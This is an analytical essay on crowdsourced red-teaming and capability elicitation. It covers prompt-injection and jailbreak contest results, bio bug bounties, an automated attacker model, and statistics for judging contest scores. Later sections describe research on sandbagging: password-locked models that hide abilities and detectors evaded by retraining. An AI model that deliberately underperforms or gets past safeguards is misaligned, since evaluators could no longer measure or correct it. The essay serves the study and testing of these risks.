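The rates are useful for comparing models, but they don't predict how often attacks succeed in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their separate filters. But an attacker had only one chance to influence the agent in each conversation, so the contest did not cover attacks that build up over several turns. Most models ran without extended reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of three exceptions, so a lack of reasoning doesn't explain its high rate.

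Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that a challenge with $300,000 in prizes opened in October 2026. Gray Swan says in *Latest News* that this is its largest prize pool so far.

### Low rates and broken models

A success rate of half a percent sounds reassuring until one counts the attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

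$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The crowd made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, and about 60 succeeded. At that rate of 0.5 percent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 139 attempts and a 95 percent chance after 598.

The results for Opus show that real attempts aren't independent. If participants had divided their attempts evenly among the 37 scenarios, with the same 0.5 percent chance of success in each, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attacks, but 24 had none. Either some scenarios were much easier than others, or participants concentrated on a few of them. So an attacker who needs one particular action from the agent can't learn much from the average success rate.

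The rate also reflects how hard it is to find an attack, and reusing a known one is easier. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, at least half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked again. One participant's group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zou and colleagues also replayed a selection of successful attacks from the 2025 contest. One query per scenario broke models in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios, and ten queries broke most models in nearly all of them.

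A crowd with many beginners will have a lower success rate against the same model. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest with 11 challenges, run by Hack The Box and the security company HackerOne. Of 504 registered entrants, 217 solved at least one challenge, 213 solved the easiest and 74 solved the hardest. Only one of the 93 who solved fewer than ten challenges solved the hardest. Recruiting more people like the other 92 would lower the success rate per attempt without making the model safer.

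An attacker's costs depend less on who takes part. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes the gap between models' safeguards as hundredfold.

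### Crowds, fixed tests and AI attackers

A fixed test replays a stored set of attacks. It is easy to run and exposes every model to the same attacks, but the result depends on where those attacks came from. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all the models. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus. Opus would have had a perfect score on a test built only from the Qwen attacks, even though the crowd successfully attacked it in 13 scenarios.

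Real attackers also adapt to the model they are attacking. The US standards agency NIST gives this as a reason for using competitions, where people can change their approach when a defence stops them. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to put its developer's instructions ahead of conflicting ones from users or outside text. The trained model scored about as high as possible on a fixed in-house test of prompt injection, but people who adapted their attacks still succeeded about 12 percent of the time, down from 36 percent before the training.

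*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared a human crowd with an automated search on a selected subset of cases where fixed tests had suggested safety. The crowd succeeded in every case, and the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. Crowds generally have an advantage in such comparisons because a crowd counts as successful if any member succeeds, while a program may get only one run.

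By 2026, AI attackers were outperforming at least the typical human attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while they learned to resist it. OpenAI tested it on a replica of Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers, although its training had not included these scenarios. The accompanying paper, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), reports that GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack and did better when it could try attacks on the target first.

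The 13 percent human figure is more likely to be an average over individual attacks or people than the crowd's combined result. In the original competition, Opus 4.5 held out in the most scenarios, and participants still broke it in 35 percent of them. They must have done at least as well against GPT-5.1, which took part in the second wave. GPT-Red's 84 percent may still be higher than the whole crowd's result, but the published comparison doesn't establish that.

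GPT-Red also beat a live system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That figure is weak evidence about other attackers, because the model was trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

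Automation helps human contestants too. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites an analysis of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5 percent of the time and manual ones 47.6 percent. Skill may explain some of the difference, if the better participants were more likely to write programs.

Crowds still supply many of the attacks used in fixed tests. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan tests new models with attacks from 19 public competitions, and the company has collected 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, a single attempt has an estimated 5.7 percent chance of getting past the safeguards on chemical weapons and a 6.2 percent chance on biological ones. The chemical figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4 percent. Because the attacks come from a stored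 collection, people who adapted their attacks to these models could probably succeed more often.

### Bounties for defeating biological safeguards

Developers also pay outsiders directly, especially for getting past safeguards against biological misuse. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its occasional contests into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Its earlier rounds include the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025).

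| Announced | Model | What a universal jailbreak had to defeat | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app | five biosafety questions | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | a ten-level biological and chemical challenge | – |

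In the two middle rounds, a winner had to get all the answers with one prompt, starting from a fresh chat and without setting off the moderation system. The GPT-5 round also offered a smaller prize of $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts, as a patient attacker could.

These programmes are closer to a hired team than to an open crowd. Applicants give OpenAI their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Vetting makes sense when a winning entry produces dangerous information, but it also makes the results hard to interpret. OpenAI didn't mention in its July announcement whether anyone had won the earlier rewards, and it could have raised the prize in either case. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that outsiders can't tell which submissions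 a company has accepted, or why.

Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks, according to the same essay, and has published more about how it judges them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol for testing Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations for harmful content. Participants get eight forbidden questions and try to find one strategy that works on all of them. An answer counts as a success if it scores at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic treats an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the eight.

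This scoring rule directly compares a model's accessible ability with its underlying ability. Gray Swan's judges generally check whether a violation happened, while Anthropic's also assess how good the forbidden answer was. The cut-off of half marks is somewhat arbitrary, since an answer could earn them and still omit the most important step.

Anthropic's bounty supplied 15 of the 28 jailbreaks in a study described below, though most of the 28 don't get past the company's current classifiers. Even long human red-teaming doesn't guarantee that safeguards will hold. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report a fully automated attack that defeated safeguards which had survived thousands of hours of it.

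### How much ability is lost on the way

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, for example because the model has to handle a long and complicated prompt as well as the question. Researchers call this loss in quality a jailbreak tax. If the tax is large, a crowd that gets past the safeguards will still underestimate what the helpful-only model can do.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax at Anthropic. They applied the 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. Because the questions were harmless, the models would also answer them normally, which provided a baseline. For each jailbreak the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker would. If $B$ is the normal score and $J$ the score under a jailbreak,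 the relative loss is

$$\frac{B - J}{B}$$

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its score (20.4 percentage points) when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 percent (7.1 points) when it could reason at maximum length. Stronger models were better at understanding complicated prompts. The most effective automated attack in the study lowered Opus's score by just 2 percent. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks to weaken a model when they argue that it is safe to release.

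Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of older models by Nikolić and colleagues, which found a much wider range of losses, from almost nothing to more than 90 percent depending on the attack. A crowd that wants useful answers will tend to keep the attacks with a small loss, so the average over all 28 jailbreaks probably overstates the loss for a skilled attacker.

The loss could be larger on dangerous work than on these tests, for two reasons. Guessing earns some marks on multiple-choice questions, which hides part of the loss. The loss also grew with the amount of reasoning a test required, from 12.0 percent on a biology test that relies mainly on recall to 21.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, although five benchmarks are too few to establish the trend.

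In a preliminary experiment on a longer agentic task, the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 fell by 40 percent on average under a subset of the jailbreaks. The researchers could measure this directly because they had the same model without its refusals. An outside crowd has no such baseline, so if its jailbreaks yield a mediocre plan for a long task, it can't tell whether the model is mediocre at planning or the jailbreak made the plan worse.

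## What a crowd's best result says about the upper limit

A contest's top score depends on how many teams entered as well as on the model. The best of 100 teams of mixed skill will usually score higher than the best of seven, even though the model is the same and no team has improved. To estimate the most a model can do from a contest, an evaluator has to work out how much the number of teams contributed to the top score and how much higher a larger crowd might have scored.

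### The best of N teams

Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen team scores at most $x$. The best of $N$ teams scores at most $x$ only if every team does. If the teams are independent, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{best} \le x) = F(x)^N$$

If teams' scores followed a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, about 97.7 percent of teams would score below 70. With seven teams, the chance that nobody reaches 70 would be $0.977^7$, or 85 percent. With 100 teams, it would be 10 percent.

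The expected top score is $50 + 10\,m_N$, where $m_N$ is the expected highest of $N$ draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, tabulates the expected distance between the highest and lowest draws, and $m_N$ is half that distance because the curve is symmetric. For 100 draws the distance is 5.015, so the expected top score is about 75.1.

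| Teams | Expected best, independent teams | Expected best, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 7 | 63.5 | 59.6 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 60.9 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 67.7 |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 72.9 |
| 10,000 | 88.5 | 77.2 |

The expected best score keeps rising as the crowd grows, though more and more slowly, because a bell curve has no upper end. In this model, a contest's top score estimates what a crowd of that size finds. If 10,000 comparable teams are going to try the AI model after its release, the organiser of a 100-team contest should expect someone to beat the contest's best score by about 13 points.

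### Teams that share models and ideas

Real teams aren't independent. They use the same few models, read the same write-ups and often start from the same commercial coding agent. *Asymptotics in Multiple Hypotheses Testing under Dependence* (2024) represents correlated observations by splitting each one into a shared part and an individual part. For the scores in the example, that gives

$$X_i = 50 + 10\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right)$$

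Here $U$ is the same for every team, $Z_i$ is specific to team $i$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two teams' scores. $U$ shifts all the scores equally and averages zero, so only the $Z_i$ terms raise the expected best score, which becomes $50 + 10\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_N$. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed a general way to derive such results from the independent case. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 teams scores 67.7 on average, about the same as the best of 16 independent teams.

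A single contest can't show how large the shared part was, because the scores differ only through the $Z_i$. If every entrant had played ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, under which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent at best, their scores could have clustered far below what the model could do. Adding entrants with the same harness would have done little to correct that shortfall.

Correlation is an even bigger problem when evaluators want to confirm a result. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) point out in *Phantom Evidence* that when successes share the same model, shortcut or leaked answer, each additional one adds less evidence. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 scores is only about as precise as the average of two independent ones. A large crowd of similar teams is much better at finding a high score than at establishing the typical score.

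### When the bell curve is wrong

Scores often have a ceiling, as in Palisade's first contest, where four agents tied at 19 out of 20. Fitting a bell curve to such scores would underestimate both the spread among good teams and the best result to expect from a larger crowd.

Organisers can avoid assuming a bell curve by calculating from the actual scores how well a smaller crowd would have done. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed something similar for machine-learning experiments, reporting the expected best result as a function of the computing budget. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, found that the original formula tends to give answers that are too low, and derived an unbiased one. For a contest, the unbiased version takes every possible group of $k$ entrants and averages their best scores. Applied to the scores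 that Petrov and Volkov published, it gives:

| Agents chosen at random | AI vs. Humans (20 challenges) | Cyber Apocalypse (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 18.7 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 20.0 |

In the first contest, any three agents would have given almost the same best score as all seven, but because of the ceiling, we can't tell whether the others could have raised it on harder challenges. In the second, the curve was still rising steeply at the full number of entrants, because the top score came from a single agent. The method can't be used to forecast the best score for more teams than took part.

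Scores can also have a much longer upper tail than a bell curve. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 bug bounty programmes on HackerOne. The share of people with more than $x$ rewarded finds in one programme fell roughly as $1/x^{1.63}$. With a tail like that, ten times as many people would multiply the top person's expected count by about four. The pattern must break down at some point, but the paper gives two different cut-offs, about 40 finds in the text and 400 in a figure caption.

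### The winner's luck

The highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the winner is. If 100 identical agents each solve half of all challenges of a certain kind, and each attempts 20 of them, the best agent will typically solve 15 or 16. An organiser who published that score as the setup's success rate would report 75 or 80 percent when the true rate is 50 percent.

When teams differ in skill as well as luck, the size of the error depends on how much of the variation comes from each. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the teams' true abilities and $\varepsilon$ that of the luck in a single run. If both follow bell curves around the mean $\mu$, a team that scores $x$ has an expected true ability of

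$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \varepsilon^2}\,(x - \mu)$$

With $\tau = 8$ and $\varepsilon = 6$, the scores have the same standard deviation of 10 as before, and the fraction is 0.64. The winner of a 100-team contest scores 75.1 on average but has a true ability of only about 66, which is what it would score on average in a rerun on fresh tasks.

Rerunning only the winner may also miss the best team. The highest true ability among the 100 teams is about 70 on average, but the team that has it may have been unlucky and come fifth. Organisers could rerun the top ten entries instead, but if they then report the highest of the ten new scores, they have selected for luck again. To avoid this, they would need another set of tasks for the final measurement.

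Even a lucky success proves that the model can do a task, but a large crowd also has more chances to get past a faulty check. If the grader is a language model that wrongly accepts 2 percent of failed attempts, there is an 87 percent chance that it will pass at least one of 100 independent teams on a task the tested model can't do.

Kamitani and Shirakawa describe the same problem in science, where researchers who try many analyses can report the most convincing one. They recommend measuring how often a procedure gives a convincing result when there is nothing to find. Contest organisers could do this by secretly including an impossible task and counting how many entries the grader accepts. Turtayev and colleagues did a similar check when they tested guessed answers on InterCode-CTF.

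### Solved by someone, or by one setup

A crowd's results are often pooled, with a task counting as solved if any team solved it. The pooled score can be very different from the best team's score. For an extreme example, take 20 tasks and 100 teams, each with an independent 3 percent chance of solving any given task:

| Measure | Tasks solved out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Average team | 0.6 |
| Best single team | usually 3 |
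| All teams pooled | about 19 |

All three scores come from the same performance. The pooled score applies to an attacker who can make 100 attempts and easily tell which one worked. An attacker with one attempt should expect the average. The best team's score matters if one setup is better than the others, but in this example the team's three successes are due only to luck, and it would probably solve none or one of 20 new tasks.

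Publishing the winning methods can let one person reproduce a pooled score. If each of the 19 solutions works reliably once known, anyone who collects them can solve those 19 tasks, but they still have no advantage on a twentieth task that needs a new idea.

### Whether the search is finished

A discovery curve shows how many different kinds of success a crowd has found as the number of attempts grows. The search is unfinished while the curve is still rising, but once it flattens, further attempts of the same sort will mostly repeat kinds of success already found.

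Ecologists have long faced this problem when counting species from a limited sample. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to fuzzing (testing software with random inputs). The simplest is the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation belongs to a kind nobody has seen:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. A kind seen only once could easily have been missed, so if there are many such kinds, many others are probably missing from the sample.

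Say a contest produces 40 successes of 12 kinds. Three kinds occur 14, nine and five times, three occur twice, and six occur once. The estimated chance that the next success will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of successes, which is $6/40$, or about 15 percent. Chao1, a formula Böhme uses, gives an estimate of the total number of kinds. It adds roughly $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ to the number already seen, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. Here that gives about 18 kinds, of which the crowd has found 12.

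Forty successes are far too few for a firm conclusion. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guaranteed margin of error for independent samples, which at 95 percent confidence is 83 percentage points for 40 observations and about 5 for 10,000. The actual error is usually smaller because the guarantee has to hold in the worst case.

Böhme tested the approach by fuzzing real software. After half a day and 63.6 million inputs on one image-processing library, the fuzzer had followed 447 paths through the program exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about seven in a million. After a full day, it was below one in a million. By the end of a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths but had found no crashes.

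The forecasts went wrong when the fuzzer's search changed. Ten minutes into the run, it had covered 70.5 percent of the code, and the extrapolation predicted that it would reach 71.7 percent five minutes later. It actually reached 83.3 percent, because the fuzzer builds on inputs that have already reached new code. People in a contest also build on earlier discoveries, and one participant's new idea can lead to many others. A flat curve may therefore only mean that nobody has had such an idea yet.

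The estimate also covers only what the searchers could try. Böhme compares this limit to that of a light trap, which won't catch insects that ignore light. If a contest gives entrants only the public product, its discovery curve does not measure what they could find with access to the model's weights.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a refined version of Good-Turing to language models to estimate how much knowledge a model has not yet expressed. The method extrapolates from the counts of rarely seen items to what further queries would bring up. It could in principle help with elicitation, but it has the same limits, because the counts contain no information about items that the chosen prompts would never bring up.

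### A linear count of successes

In Gray Swan's late-2025 prompt injection competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This shows that the success rate stayed about the same, but not whether the crowd kept finding new weaknesses until the end. The pattern would have been the same if one participant had found a method on the first day that worked 3 percent of the time and everyone had then repeated it.

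Dziemian and colleagues found signs of such repetition. For several models the line became steeper partway through, which they attribute to participants discovering effective methods and reusing them. The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. Good-Turing treats every observation as an independent draw, but one person's repeated attempts with a favourite method are not independent.

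The answer also depends on what counts as a kind of attack. After the competition, the researchers sorted the attacks into 27 broad strategies. The rarest covers about 1,550 attempts, of which around 30 succeeded. No strategy occurs exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new one is zero. If every different text counts as a kind, the estimate is close to 100 percent, because the organisers had deleted exact duplicates on the same model and scenario, and almost every remaining text occurs only once. A useful definition lies somewhere in between, and the organisers would have to choose it before looking at the results.

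Counting people instead of attempts deals with part of the problem. Dziemian and colleagues describe five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios. Four of the groups came from one participant each, and the fifth came from nine. Four of the 13 individual discoveries were therefore of a kind that only one person found, which gives a Good-Turing estimate of about 31 percent for the chance that the next discovery would be of a new kind. Five groups selected for their breadth are too few to rely on, but they fit an unfinished search better than a finished one. The published results don't include how many kinds the crowd had found by each date.

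### Forecasting from near misses

If 100 independent teams all fail at a task, the share of such teams that could succeed is probably below 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). But if the true share is one in 1,000, there is a 90 percent chance that all 100 teams will fail, and a 63 percent chance that at least one will succeed when 1,000 comparable teams try after release.

Near misses contain more information than a list of failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each question, even when that probability was tiny. It then used extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict how high the probability would be for the riskiest question in a much larger set.

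Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one question in $n$ exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-d}$$

and fits the constants $c$ and $d$ to the ten riskiest questions in the small sample. To take invented numbers, let the one-in-100 question have a 0.1 percent chance of producing the harmful answer and the one-in-1,000 question a 1 percent chance. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\ln Q$ by two thirds. The forecast is 4.6 percent for the one-in-10,000 question and 13 percent for the one-in-100,000 question.

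The team tested this on questions about 19 dangerous substances, using Claude models that are now obsolete. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast how risky the worst question would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72 percent of cases, and too low in 34 percent. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the sampled questions instead of only the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low in 72 percent of cases.

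*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the $F(x)^N$ formula directly. It estimates, from a sample of 30 percent of 7,725 queries, the chance that the worst of the remaining queries would exceed a given level of risk, and the estimates were reliable. The test was fairly easy because the full set consisted of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, and the unseen part was only about twice as large as the sample.

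To use these methods, contest organisers would have to record more than a list of solved challenges, which omits near misses. They would have to either run each setup many times and estimate its chance of success, or give partial credit. The forecasts also assume that future questions come from the same source as the tested ones. Most of what contestants do is adapt to the model, and Jones and colleagues did not study adversaries who do this.

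The fitted curve can't show an upper limit either, because the formula takes $Q(n)$ towards 100 percent as $n$ grows, whatever the data. Extreme-value theory has another family of curves with a finite end point, but the top few scores are weak evidence of which family is right.

### More entrants or more effort from each

Adding entrants may lower the effort that each one makes, because each has a smaller chance of winning. A standard model in contest theory makes an entrant's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. If $N$ equal entrants compete for a prize $V$, each does best by spending

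$$\frac{V(N-1)}{N^2}$$

With a $7,500 prize, each of seven entrants would put in about $918 worth of effort, and each of 100 would put in about $74, so total effort would rise only from about $6,400 to about $7,400.

Whether the larger field does better depends on how much effort affects a team's score. In the bell-curve example, going from seven independent teams to 100 adds 11.6 points to the expected best. The smaller budgets would cancel this gain if each tenfold cut in effort lowered a team's score by about 10.6 points, or by 7.5 points if the correlation between teams were 0.5. So more entrants help most when success depends on having an unusual idea, and fewer, better-funded ones when it depends on long, steady work. Entrants also have motives other than money, as Alias Robotics' 500 hours of design work suggest.

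Maillart and colleagues found that the number of flaws discovered in bug bounty programmes grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, so doubling the number of researchers was associated with about 2.1 times as many finds. Individuals ran out of ideas quickly, and a tenth find by the same person in one programme was only about 1.4 percent as likely as a first. The paper concludes that researchers complement one another because each brings different skills.

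This evidence is weaker than it looks. The data consist of rewards paid, so the study presumably counts only researchers who found at least one flaw. Popular software may also have more flaws and attract more researchers. The study couldn't measure how long anyone searched, and it predates the AI agents that now do much of this work.

Someone running automated attacks faces a similar choice between many cheap attempts and fewer good ones. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on a cheap model or on a stronger one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per attempt. Choosing this way identified the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the option that won more often.

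### The same compute for one team

A crowd of 100 teams uses about 100 times as much compute as a single team, so anyone could get some of the crowd's advantage by running one agent 100 times. Separating the effect of extra compute from the effect of having many teams requires a control in which one team gets the crowd's total compute, with the same model and tasks.

With the numbers from the section on luck, an average team with a true ability of 50 and run-to-run luck of 6 points would get a best score of about 65 from 100 runs. The crowd's best is 75. Repetition would therefore account for 15 points of the crowd's 25-point lead over a single average run. On fresh tasks, with one run each, the team would fall back to 50 and the crowd's winner to about 66. The crowd contributed that 16-point difference by finding a better setup.

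The control team should be free to divide the compute as it likes, because AISI's budget experiments found that many short runs are best on some tasks and one long run on others. It should also be free to change its scaffold between runs, as any competent team would. If it still solves fewer tasks than the pooled crowd, the remaining difference comes from the variety of the entrants or their extra hours of human work. The second in-house team described earlier can help separate these two causes.

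Petrov and Volkov report design hours for some entrants but no compute budgets, so nobody can control for compute in Palisade's contests. Doing so could change the conclusion. Dodge and colleagues found several published comparisons of language models in which the researchers would have picked a different winner if they had used more or less compute.

### Which claims need assumptions

| Claim after a contest | What it requires |
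|---|---|
| The model can do this task | one success that passes a reliable check, under stated conditions |
| This setup solves about 66 percent of such tasks | a rerun on fresh tasks of the same kind |
| The crowd found more than one team could | a control team with the same model, tasks and total compute |
| Ten times as many teams would add about 7 points | the shape of the upper tail, the correlation between teams, and a test without a ceiling |
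| Few new kinds of success remain | an agreed definition of a kind, many independent searchers, and search methods that don't change |
| Nobody can get more than this from the model | an argument that rules out methods nobody has tried |

Running more tests can settle only the first three claims. The next two are forecasts, which an evaluator can partly check by hiding some of the contest's results and predicting them from the rest. No amount of contest data can establish the last claim, because a crowd that has reached the model's limit can produce the same scores as a crowd that is missing one idea.

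## What crowds cannot test, and what they cost

Contest entrants can only find what the rules let them try. More entrants don't help if none of them can fine-tune the model, or if the task is too dangerous to give to strangers.

A public contest normally starts after the developer has decided to release the model. Entrants get the product with its safeguards on, and if the weights are closed, they usually can't fine-tune it. Their results can still justify testing the model again. In 2024 AISI listed new third-party agent frameworks among the reasons to retest a released model, because they may let users elicit new abilities.

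The remedy is earlier and deeper access, which developers can grant or refuse. AISI has received non-public tooling and details of safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand a model and relies on the companies' goodwill. A crowd can also work before release, as Gray Swan's did on some models in 2025, although its participants could only send the models text.

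### Abilities that prompting may not reveal

Access matters most when a model has an ability that it doesn't show. To find out which elicitation methods can uncover such an ability, researchers need a model that they know has one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They could measure the hidden ability by using the password, and they then tried to recover it without the password.

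These models are now obsolete, but the results show why evaluators want fine-tuning access. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good answer often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on good answers to one kind of problem also restored performance on other kinds, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. But when Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations that were often wrong, some of the ability stayed hidden no matter how many they added. That could become a serious limit for a model that outperforms every available expert, because nobody could write the correct demonstrations.

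Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Besides password-locked models, they built a kind that is harder to unlock, using circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, good prompts recovered the hidden ability of both kinds, but steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken models.

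In those experiments the researchers knew that the models were hiding something, but a real evaluator doesn't know whether a model is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models and handed them to a blue team of three or four people, who had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Both were versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one.

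Cedar did badly on many kinds of task unless the prompt began with a particular string of special tokens. Oak did badly only on hacking tasks, and its password was two-space indentation in the list of available tools. It did well with that indentation and underperformed with the usual four spaces.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, but could not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that Cedar, one of the two dishonest ones, was the only model fit to deploy. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, it caught Cedar but still classified only two of the five correctly.

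Taylor and colleagues later found that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a rise doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. That doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do. The researchers recommend that developers train models on correct answers as a precaution, but warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without having been deliberately trained to.

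The training examples have to match the situation in which the model underperforms. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, trained small open models to fail maths word problems only when the prompt contained a line about an external audit. They then fine-tuned one of them on 50 correct solutions to problems whose prompts lacked that line. Its accuracy on prompts with the line fell from 4 to 1 percent.

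Their main experiment tested a detector that compares answers given with and without the audit line. At first it told the two apart almost perfectly, scoring 0.978 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Nearly all the signal came from the phrase "I think", which appeared in 53 of 60 sandbagged answers and none of the others. The researchers retrained the model twice to remove such clues, which took minutes each time on a single machine. The detector's score fell to 0.560, but the audit line still cut the model's accuracy by 40 points.

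Crude sandbagging leaves traces that a crowd could notice. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a small Llama model that answered E or F to 58 percent of multiple-choice questions when told to underperform. A model that imitates a weaker one may not show this pattern. Other checks require access to the model's weights. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that small random changes to a sandbagging model's weights often raised its score. Anyone with that access can usually also fine-tune the model, which already brings out hidden abilities. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges this about its own methods.

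A crowd that can only prompt has less to work with than the blue team had in its first phase, but it tries a wider variety of approaches. Contestants write their own scaffolds and format them differently, so some would probably have used two-space indentation and unlocked Oak without noticing, though nobody would have typed Cedar's password by chance. A crowd may therefore uncover abilities hidden by some accident of training, but it is poor protection against a model or developer that hides them on purpose.

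### Tasks too dangerous to hand out

Hack The Box can give its challenges to thousands of strangers because the targets are practice machines and a program can check each answer immediately. Each answer is a secret string that is worthless once the contest ends. In a contest on biological weapons, a winning entry would be dangerous. Judges would need scarce expertise or laboratory work to confirm that it was correct, and readers could learn from the task list alone which steps the evaluators considered most important.

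Organisers can use harmless proxy tasks, as Zhu and colleagues did with ordinary biology questions, if they can justify extrapolating from the results to dangerous tasks. Otherwise they can restrict entry to vetted people who agree to secrecy, as OpenAI does for its biological bounties, but this excludes most of the crowd.

A contest with harmless tasks can still produce a dangerous method. A scaffold that gets much more out of a model on hacking puzzles may also help with real break-ins once its author publishes it. The argument for holding the contest anyway is that attackers may find the same method themselves, and defenders who learn of it first have time to strengthen safeguards and repair software.

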